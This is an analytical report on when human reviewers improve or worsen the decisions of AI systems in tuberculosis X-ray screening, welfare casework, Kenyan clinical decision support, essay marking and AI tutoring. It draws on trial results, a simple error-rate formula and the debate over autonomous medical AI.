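WHO's panel noted that radiologists often disagree with one another about an X-ray, and sometimes with their own earlier reading. X-ray software normally gives the same image the same score every time, which is an advantage but is easy to mistake for accuracy.

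Statisticians separate the two by splitting the average squared error of decisions on like cases:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average decision and the right one. Variance is how far the decisions spread around their average. A fixed rule removes the variance but not the bias.

Suppose four caseworkers each handle an identical claim that should pay $100, and they award $80, $90, $110 and $120. Their average award is $100, so their bias is zero, and their average squared error equals their variance, 250. A program that pays $85 every time has no variance and a bias of $15, so its average squared error is 15², or 225. By this measure the program is slightly better than the caseworkers, although it underpays every claimant. If it paid $80, its average squared error would be 400 and the caseworkers would be better.

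A consistent mistake is easier to correct than one that varies. Adding $15 to each payment would eliminate the program's error, whereas no single adjustment would fix the caseworkers' awards. But somebody first has to know that the right amount is $100, and the agency won't find the bias if it tests the program only against the agency's earlier decisions.

A fixed rule for a yes-or-no decision gets all cases of the same kind right or all of them wrong. Suppose 1,000 people with the same entitlement apply to an office where caseworkers wrongly refuse such claims one time in ten. The office refuses about 100 people, and some of them will succeed if they apply again and get a different caseworker. A program with the wrong rule for that entitlement refuses all 1,000, and refuses them again if they reapply. This kind of shared error led to the exclusions from Serbia's Social Card registry.

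No two X-ray images are identical, so shared errors in screening tend to cluster in certain groups, such as people with lung scars from earlier tuberculosis. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another clinic may get much the same score if both clinics use the same product. An update can also change the scores at every clinic at once, so Scott and colleagues advise programmes to reassess their thresholds after each new version.

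Language models may not even be consistent, because they build a reply one piece of text at a time and usually choose at random among the likely continuations. Operators can set a model to always use the most likely continuation, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the reply, as can a slight rewording of the question. Testers should run each case several times, reword it, and report how often the decision changes. Taking the majority answer from several runs usually reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct an error the model makes every time.

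### Checks before claiming that the software is better

An official should be able to answer yes to each of these questions before telling a minister that the software outperforms the people it would replace.

- Did the test use local data, with the version and threshold the programme will use? Mozambique's tuberculosis programme adopted one product's default threshold of 0.5 while it waited for local calibration, according to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*. At the HIV clinic in that study, staff made their decisions independently of the score, so a poor threshold could do little harm. A clinic with nobody to read the image would not have that protection.

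- Did the testers report results for each important group? In South Africa, if researchers picked one person with tuberculosis and one without it at random, the software gave the ill person the higher score 85 per cent of the time among people without HIV, but 76 per cent of the time among people with HIV. It also did worse among people over 55 and those who had had tuberculosis before. Separate thresholds help only up to a point. Worodria and colleagues found that they reduced many of the differences between countries and groups, but not the problems for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or those with a history of tuberculosis. In Uganda, adjusting the threshold for age and sex raised sensitivity by only about two percentage points.

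- Did the testers count unreadable images, and take the images with the clinic's own equipment and staff? WHO's draft specification warns that extreme obesity or a severely deformed chest can also prevent a clear view of the lungs. Patients like these belong in the results, with a note of what happened to them.

- Did the testers account for missing records? In Uganda, 542 eligible people had no recorded X-ray result, and about one in ten of those asked for sputum did not provide it. Scott and colleagues had to set aside 9,884 of the 20,770 people who had screened positive in the original studies because they lacked a valid X-ray or sputum result. If the missing people differ from the rest, the accuracy figures may be wrong. The testers can recalculate them under a pessimistic assumption, as Sung and colleagues did for people with low scores, and see whether the software still does better.

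- Did anyone follow up the negatives? A programme can test a random sample of people with low scores, taking more from just below the threshold, and search treatment registers for those who fall ill later. A later diagnosis is not always a missed one, because the person may have caught the disease since. But *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, which followed people without symptoms for five years, reports that 14 of the 18 who later received a diagnosis already had signs of active or inactive tuberculosis on a detailed scan at the start. The programme will need to repeat this check after launch, since both the software and the people it screens will change.

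## Testing whether a human reviewer improves the result

Once a clinic or welfare office knows how often its software is wrong, it can test whether a reviewer would reduce the errors. A reviewer corrects some of the software's mistakes but also changes some right answers to wrong ones. If the software is already accurate, the reviewer has few mistakes to correct and can add more errors than they remove, even if they would improve the results of a less accurate system.

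### When review reduces errors

Suppose the software gets a share e of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, and spoils a share w of the outputs that were right. After review, the share of cases with a wrong decision is:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term is the errors the reviewer left in place, and the second is the errors the reviewer added. Review therefore reduces errors only if

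ec > (1 − e)w

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, with a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of errors and changes 4 per cent of right answers to wrong ones.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 (11.2%) |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 (5.8%) |

The break-even point is e = w/(c + w), which is 6.25 per cent for this reviewer. If e is lower, an office would make fewer errors without the reviewer.

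Both c and w are likely to change with the software. A better version may leave only the difficult errors, which reviewers are less likely to catch. Reviewers who seldom see a mistake may also stop looking for one. They may override less too, which would reduce w. An office therefore can't reuse one set of measurements for every later version.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If A is the harm avoided by correcting an error and B is the harm done by changing a right answer to a wrong one, review does more good than harm when ecA > (1 − e)wB. When the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the reviewer in the table does more good than harm if A is more than about 1.27 times B. If A is three times B, the break-even error rate falls from 6.25 to 2.2 per cent. If B is three times A, it rises to 16.7 per cent. This last case could arise in a welfare office where managers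 press caseworkers to save money and the caseworkers refuse claimants whom the software rightly approved.

The two kinds of error in tuberculosis screening do very unequal harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the software sent 6,940 home, of whom 10 had the disease. If the same reviewer read all 6,940 images, they would find 6 of the 10 and send about 277 healthy people for a laboratory test. There would be many more errors than before, but the review would still be worthwhile if missing a patient did more than about 46 times the harm of an unnecessary test, and if the clinic had somebody to read the images.

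### The trial in Kenya

The best evidence on language models in a clinic short of doctors comes from a 2025 trial that Agweyu and colleagues ran at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with a program called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The program runs OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in the background of the electronic medical record. When an officer finishes a part of the notes, such as the diagnosis, the model checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can then accept, adapt or ignore the model's advice.

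The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which patients were in the AI group.

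Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI, so the interval includes a large benefit, no effect and a small harm. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 per cent, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the team, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

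The notes were better with the AI. When the panel rated 2,000 consultations, the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 70 per cent higher in the AI group. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better written plan may not mean that the patient got better treatment. Of the adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17 per cent started treatment in the AI group and 24 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and adjusted spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with it.

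An earlier study at Penda found a more favourable result using a similar measure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Physicians who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Diagnostic errors were avoided in about one of every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference again too small to rule out chance. The reduction in errors grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so a ministry that only installs the software should expect a smaller reduction.

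Both studies involved people with an interest in the result. Several of the earlier study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw figures in the trial slightly favour working without the AI, while the adjusted odds ratio favours the AI. The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The team randomised officers, not patients, and some officers saw far more people than others. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the AI and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw an officer without the AI and 1,088 saw one with it. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever treated them,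 the AI group would look worse for reasons unrelated to the AI.

This invented example with two clinics shows how a reversal can happen.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

Within each clinic, the failure rate is a fifth lower with the AI. The overall rate is higher with the AI because most of the AI group's patients attended the clinic where failures were more common. A few busy officers with unusually high failure rates could have the same effect.

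The adjusted figure is the better guide because it accounts for differences between the groups. But the estimate changed direction after adjustment, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect, so it is a weak reason to buy the system. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", but the 23 per cent is the reduction in the adjusted odds, and the AI group actually had slightly more failures. The AI group did better in the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical method draws each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

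### Which advice the clinicians followed

In the trial, the panel also examined 1,000 of the model's red alerts, which signal a critical concern. It judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

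The officers' responses were unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 82 of the alerts that the panel had not rated safe, the other 634 were responses to good advice, so the officers seem to have wasted a good deal of it. But the panel was working from records, while the officers had seen the patients and may have known, for example, that the clinic had run out of the recommended drug. The figures also cover only red alerts, where the model flagged a serious problem, so they may not hold for the rest of its advice.

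The trial can't show whether the model would have done better without the officers, because no group of patients received care from the model alone. In both groups, a clinical officer questioned and examined the patient. The model received only what the officer typed, so without the officer it would have needed another source of information, such as whether a child had a rash. The trial tested whether software improves a clinician's work, but a ministry considering automation needs to know whether the software works better with a clinician than alone.

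A study of the same clinics in 2024, when they used an earlier version of the tool, comes closer to measuring the clinician as a reviewer. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians examine 1,469 records. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99 per cent of them, but the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8 per cent. In 67 of those records, the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. The tool also helped in 118 cases, where a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version.

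If the clinicians kept the other 48 harmful recommendations out of the notes, they caught about 42 per cent of the harmful advice. With e at 7.8 per cent and c at 42 per cent, review reduces errors only if w is below about 3.5 per cent. The published summary does not give w. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of cases, but that figure cannot be used as w because many of those notes may not have needed changing. Following a harmful recommendation is also worse for patients than ignoring a helpful one, which leaves them with the care they would have had anyway.

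Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team had found no unsafe responses in an audit of 100 random cases from the same early version. If 7.8 per cent of responses were harmful, a sample of 100 would almost always contain at least one, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards. A funder should therefore have outside clinicians check the cases, and agree with them beforehand on what counts as harmful.

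### Results from other experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, to compare different tasks. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

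The average combines two opposite results. The combination of person and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at identifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They detected fake reviews only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

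These totals aren't enough to calculate c or w. The hotel result could come from people who corrected none of the AI's errors and spoiled about 5 per cent of its right answers, or from people who corrected half the errors and spoiled 24 per cent of the right answers. The first group would need help to spot errors, while the second would need to interfere less.

A newer analysis focuses on generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Both analyses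 also use the higher of the two solo scores as the standard, and luck in the test can raise that score slightly, so the true loss may be a little smaller.

Medical studies are similarly mixed. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which concluded that doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians in the same review did seven percentage points better with AI than without it, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other.

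Many published claims that "human plus AI works best" are based on comparing the team only with the human. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, most of which reported benefits for teams. However, researchers usually measured short-term task performance, not what happened to patients. Where the law requires a doctor to decide, an official can reasonably use the comparison with doctors working alone. If full automation is an option, the official also needs to compare the team with the software alone.

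### Why reviewers miss errors and reject good advice

Automation bias reduces c, because a reviewer who trusts the machine too much lets its errors through. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors given deliberately wrong advice by a language model on some cases diagnosed less accurately than doctors given only correct advice. The trial shows that bad advice can mislead doctors, but not how well they would have done with no advice.

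People also make the opposite mistake, distrusting a program because they have seen it make errors. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It leads to wrongful overrides, in which the reviewer replaces a right output with a wrong one, and so raises w. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its opinion too little weight. Its advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are uncertain.

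*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child welfare service where human review worked well. Staff screened reports about children and decided which needed a closer look. The software that scored these reports had miscalculated some of the information about families' past contact with the welfare system. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, staff could see the correct records and were free to use them, so they could make better decisions than the scores alone would have led to. This is good evidence that people can catch shared errors, but these staff had a separate source of information. A caseworker who sees only the score, or a nurse who cannot read the X-ray, has little to check the software's output against.

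Reviewers may also get worse at their work over time. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after clinics introduced AI, their doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it than they had before. The study was observational, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a reviewer who improves results in the first month could make them worse a year later, and doctors would miss more growths on days when the software was down.

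Reviewers can also learn from the software. In the earlier Penda study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red signal fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians had improved, but the clinicians may just have learned to write notes that avoid red signals. Only a test without the tool could distinguish the two explanations.

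### The dispute over autonomous medical care

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla draw much broader conclusions from this evidence. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to be ready by 2030 to work alone on some, and perhaps many, medical tasks that do not involve physical procedures. They cite the 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, doctors' tendency to override good advice, and the loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI.

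Most of their evidence that AI is already better comes from simulations, as they acknowledge. Medical Economics lists the main studies. In one, physicians preferred a Google system to doctors across 159 simulated consultations. In another, an OpenAI model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 difficult cases, compared with 16 per cent for 20 doctors who worked on a subset of them. A third gave doctors no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. At least one study involved patients receiving treatment. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice program to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those whose doctors adjusted it took more than 56. The difference, like the faster results in Rwanda's eye clinics, may be due as much to frequent contact as to better judgement.

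Two of the four authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online company that treats patients with AI, and his father Vinod has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing them. The physician Prasad thinks the central claim is entirely possible. The authors' interests are a good reason to examine their choice of studies closely, but don't make the analysis of 106 experiments wrong, since other people did it.

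The American Medical Association replied that doctors must remain in the loop. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. Even if true, this doesn't answer the claim that doctors make some decisions worse by reviewing them. Ranji makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that better results on things that are easy to measure, such as diagnoses and adherence to guidelines, don't always mean better care for patients, although some of these measures are closely linked to their health. He cites the Kenyan trial, where the notes improved but treatment failures did not. The trial supports his caution, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the AI.

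The physician Robert Wachter agrees that AI will often do better than doctors when given a tidy set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He doubts that patients can supply those facts themselves, and cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case. In a reply included in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that those laypeople were describing someone else's symptoms. They point to 461 real online visits in which an AI questioned patients directly. The AI's recommendations were better than the doctors', even though the doctors could see what the AI had recommended.

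Evidence from these visits is closer to what a ministry needs than any simulation. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that what appears to be the same study covered mostly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and that the physicians who judged the results were not blinded. It also notes that the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21 per cent of cases. Those patients would still need a clinician. Doctors who could see a recommendation may also not have read it.

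The *JAMA* argument could apply sooner in places with few doctors, because a reviewer with less training is likely to catch fewer errors and overrule more correct answers. But the software may also be worse there, as it was for South Africans with HIV. The argument only applies where the software is better than the local staff, which has to be tested. It is also an argument against a particular kind of review, in which a person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output. More than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis worked this way. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work between people and AI tended to do better. An office could therefore keep people for the cases they handle well without asking them to approve the rest.

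### Running the test locally

A local test should compare the reviewers alone, the software alone and the two together on the same kinds of cases. The reviewers should be the people who would do the job, with their usual workload, information and time per case. Using specialists from the capital instead would give a misleadingly good result. The same test works for a teacher who approves a tutoring program's messages or a caseworker who checks benefit decisions.

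For each case, the office needs to record the software's output before review, the final decision, and the right answer according to someone who has seen neither the output nor the decision. An override log is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the changes were right. When the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the reviewer in the first table changes 68 of every 1,000 decisions, which looks diligent, but 38 of those changes are for the worse.

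If the test runs in live clinics, the testers should assign reviewers at random within each clinic and try to keep patient numbers there similar in both groups. This would make a reversal like Penda's less likely. Otherwise they will have to rely on statistical adjustment, which is harder to explain to a minister.

The sample also needs to be larger than most offices expect. With a 5 per cent error rate, 1,000 cases contain only 50 errors from which to estimate c, so if the estimate is 60 per cent, the true value could be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent. The difference between 30 corrections and 38 spoiled answers could also be due to chance, and it would take at least 4,000 cases to detect a difference of that size reliably. Testers can save money by adding cases that they know the software gets wrong, then using its real error rate in the formula. But reviewers who meet many errors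 may become more watchful than they would be at work, so it is better to add only a few and mix them in among ordinary cases.

Some months after launch, the office should repeat the test and include cases that the reviewers decide without the software. If they do worse on those cases than they did before the launch, they are losing the skill that made their review useful.

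## Deciding how much teachers must supervise automated teaching and marking

A doctor who reviews software's advice is mainly there to catch its mistakes, but a teacher whose class is using a tutoring program may be useful even if they read very little of what it writes. Pupils tend to work harder with an adult walking round the room. A school therefore has to decide which tasks to hand to software and what it wants the teacher to do while the software is doing them.

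Software can mark work, comment on it, tutor pupils and choose the level of their next exercise. It can also make decisions with lasting effects, such as final grades, school places and exclusions. Most errors in the first four tasks can be put right. If a program gives a poor hint on Monday, the teacher can explain the point properly on Tuesday. A day of exercises at the wrong level is usually harmless too, though a pupil who spends a year on exercises that are too easy will fall behind. A pupil given a wrong final grade may lose a university place, and a correction after term has started may not get it back.

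### Automated feedback with and without human markers

*Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*, by Ferman, Lima and Riva, reports the most useful experiment on marking, because it compares software alone with software plus human markers. The experiment involved about 19,000 final-year pupils at 178 state schools in Espírito Santo, Brazil. They were practising for the essay in the national university entrance exam.

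J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the three groups in its summary *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*. In 55 schools, pupils submitted five practice essays online. Software immediately gave a rough score and pointed out problems such as spelling mistakes and informal language. About three days later, a hired marker sent a grade and comments. In another 55 schools, the software did all the grading and chose its comments from a stock set. The other 68 schools did not have the program. All 178 schools received laptops, so the laptops alone cannot explain the results.

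| Compared with schools without the program | Software plus human markers | Software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full essay score (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Grammar and spelling | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Policy proposal, a required part of the essay | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Analysis | no effect | +0.06 |
| Extra practice essays per pupil | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Teachers who felt very short of time (23% without the program) | 9% | about the same |

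A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.09 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 up by three or four places. The human markers added nothing to this small gain, but they did raise the share of pupils who found the comments on their essays very useful from 44 to 50 per cent, which software alone did not. A ministry that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have paid for the markers.

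Almost all teachers in the schools with software alone used the program to set and collect essays. In both groups, pupils discussed about 35 per cent more essays individually with their teacher. J-PAL suggests that teachers without the hired markers filled some of the gaps in the software's feedback themselves, within their usual hours. So the experiment shows that hired markers add little to pupils' scores when a teacher is already involved. It can't show how well the software would work in a school where nobody has time to discuss essays.

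Since 2020, Espírito Santo has used the results to justify buying the version without human markers, which could reach nearly 30,000 pupils a year. This seems the right choice for practice essays. But if the state had mainly wanted to relieve overworked teachers, the hired markers would have been worth considering, because only they reduced the share of teachers who felt very short of time.

### Marks that decide a pupil's future

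The Brazilian results do not show that the software's marks were accurate. Pupils can benefit from writing more essays even if the marks are slightly wrong, but in the entrance exam itself, the mark determines who gets a place.

Suppose software marks essays out of 1,000 with random errors that have a standard deviation of 60 points, and the pass mark is 600. A pupil whose essay deserves 620 would fail about 37 per cent of the time. Averaging the marks of five such essays would reduce the risk to about 23 per cent, because random errors partly cancel out. This is one reason to worry less about marking errors in practice essays than in a single exam.

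An exam board short of markers could have people re-mark only the essays that the software scored between 500 and 700. If they marked correctly, this pupil would fail only if the software scored the essay below 500, which would happen about 2 per cent of the time. Re-marking essays near the boundary would therefore prevent most of the damage from random errors, with a fraction of the work of marking every essay twice.

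It works much less well for an error that affects a whole group of essays. If the software also took 150 points off every essay written in a regional style, the same pupil's essay would score below 500 about 69 per cent of the time, and no person would see it. The board also needs people to mark a random sample from the whole range of scores, with enough essays from each region and language group to show a difference. Passing unfamiliar types of answer to a human scorer, as the Texas engine does, could help too. Appeals will catch some of the remaining mistakes, but only for pupils who know how to appeal.

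Exclusion is different because it is rare. The head teacher must already write to the parents and can also make the decision, so requiring a human decision adds little work, even in a school short of staff. None of the trials in this section tested software that decides exclusions or places.

### Tutors who approved every message

The most detailed study of human supervision of automated teaching is *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi. It reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. Some pupils received a pre-written hint when they got a question wrong. For the others, the platform opened a chat with one of 17 experienced teachers, who were randomly assigned either to write the messages or to supervise LearnLM, a Google language model adapted for teaching. When supervising,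 the teacher had to approve, edit or replace each message before the pupil saw it.

The tutors sent 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4 per cent including those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. After the trial, tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten and found nothing harmful and five factual errors, such as giving the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. Google and Eedi report this as an error rate of 0.1 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the review did not cover the 2,691 drafts that tutors had sent unchanged.

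The tutors were officially checking content, but most of their changes had little to do with mistakes, and they spent much of their effort on keeping pupils engaged. About 410 changes adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. In interviews, tutors said that pupils became frustrated by the questions and lost interest. About 310 other changes made a message clearer or fitted it better to the question, a category that includes some factual corrections, and about 180 changed the tone.

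Pupils who chatted with a human tutor or with supervised LearnLM did better than those given hints. When they tried the same question again, 93.0 per cent of the LearnLM group got it right, compared with 91.2 per cent of those with a human tutor and 65.4 per cent of those given a hint. On the first question of the next topic, which they answered without help, the figures were 66.2, 60.7 and 56.2 per cent. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on that question has a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it may be due to chance.

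A qualified teacher reviewed every message from LearnLM in the trial. There was no unsupervised group for comparison, so nobody can tell from the results whether requiring the teacher's approval improved learning, made no difference, or slowed the conversation down. The results are good evidence for supervised tutoring, but a ministry should not cite them to support removing the teacher.

Having tutors approve every message also saves little labour. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors could handle 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it, but each chat took longer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* estimates that a tutor's capacity would rise from about 35 sessions an hour to 41, so a country short of tutors would still need almost as many of them. The software cost less than half a penny per session, and nearly all the remaining cost of 86 pence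 was the tutor's pay.

### Trials in schools short of teachers

In a Nigerian trial, teachers supervised the room but did not approve the chatbot's messages. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), reports the trial, which took place in nine state schools in Benin City, Edo State. Pupils aged about 15 stayed after school for two 90-minute sessions a week over six weeks. They worked in pairs on English with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers had three days' training, supplied the opening prompt for each session and walked round to keep pupils on task, but did not teach. Each session had about 30 pupils, or 15 pairs chatting at once, and would have needed five tutors if a tutor had to approve each message as in the UK trial.

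Pupils who won a place in the extra sessions by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, and 0.21 higher in the school's ordinary English exam. But the comparison pupils had no extra sessions, so the gain includes the effect of up to 18 more hours of English. The same hours with a textbook might have produced some of it. About 36 per cent of the pupils with a place and 50 per cent of the others also missed the final test, though the effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues made cautious assumptions about the missing pupils. They also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year. A funder should ignore that projection, because it assumes that pupils would go on learning at the same rate for six times as long.

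Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that avoids the problem of extra hours, because the software replaced part of pupils' normal lessons. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in late 2025. Half the classes used Google's chatbot, Gemini, in about half their lessons, with a mode designed to guide pupils towards an answer. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion. After eight weeks, these classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Google ran the trial of its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests.

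Results varied widely around the average. Pupils in grade 8 gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while those in grade 7 did slightly worse than their comparison classes, although there were only 16 grade 7 classes. Pupils who started with better maths gained more, as did stronger and better-off pupils in Nigeria, so a teacher with a few spare minutes in a session should probably spend them with struggling pupils.

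Google says the teachers were as essential as the software. That is plausible, but no class used Gemini without a teacher, so the programme did not test it. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the devices and dealt with faults, and a ministry that copies the programme should include this role in its staffing plan.

An older trial in Ghana came closer to teaching without a teacher. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, studied Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use by phone through WhatsApp. Rori takes pupils through more than 500 short lessons, giving a hint and then a worked solution when they get stuck. In five schools, pupils used it for two half-hour study periods a week in 2023, while teachers were there only to fix technical problems. Between February and August, these pupils' scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points,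 compared with 2.1 points in six other schools. The effect size was 0.36, and Rori cost about $5 per pupil.

That result is encouraging for places with very few teachers, but it is weaker than it looks. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools at random but analysed the results as if they had assigned each pupil individually. With only 11 schools, one unusually good head teacher could account for some of the difference. A quarter of the pupils missed the second test, and one of the researchers worked for the school network that created Rori.

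The trials in Ghana and Nigeria had different subjects, tests, software and lengths, so the larger effect in Ghana can't show how much teacher supervision matters.

### When software does the pupil's work for them

Teaching software can also raise pupils' practice scores while harming their learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some Turkish high-school pupils an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for maths practice. Others got a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and the rest used their notes and textbooks. Compared with the textbook group, practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the hint version. In a later exam without software, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than the textbook group, while those who had used the hint version did about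 as well.

Having a teacher check the chatbot's answers for mistakes would not have solved this, because a pupil who copies a correct answer still hasn't worked it out. The design of the software was the better safeguard. In Sierra Leone, Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1 per cent of its messages, according to an analysis Google ran using another Gemini model. In the first week, a quarter of all messages came from conversations in which pupils mainly wanted the answer, but over the whole trial the share was 5 per cent.

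Teachers may therefore do more good by shaping the software before the lesson than by supervising it during the lesson. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) offers some support. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the tools improved results on supervised, in-person exams in a trial of 7,200 students. But universities have more staff than most of the schools in this section, and the trial did not test what would have happened if the same instructors had spent their time supervising instead.

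The Turkish results also mean that a school should not judge a tutoring program by the work pupils do while using it. A short paper test every few weeks, with devices switched off, would take little effort and show whether pupils can do the work on their own.

### What the teacher is there to do

"Teacher supervision" can mean at least four jobs, which need different skills.

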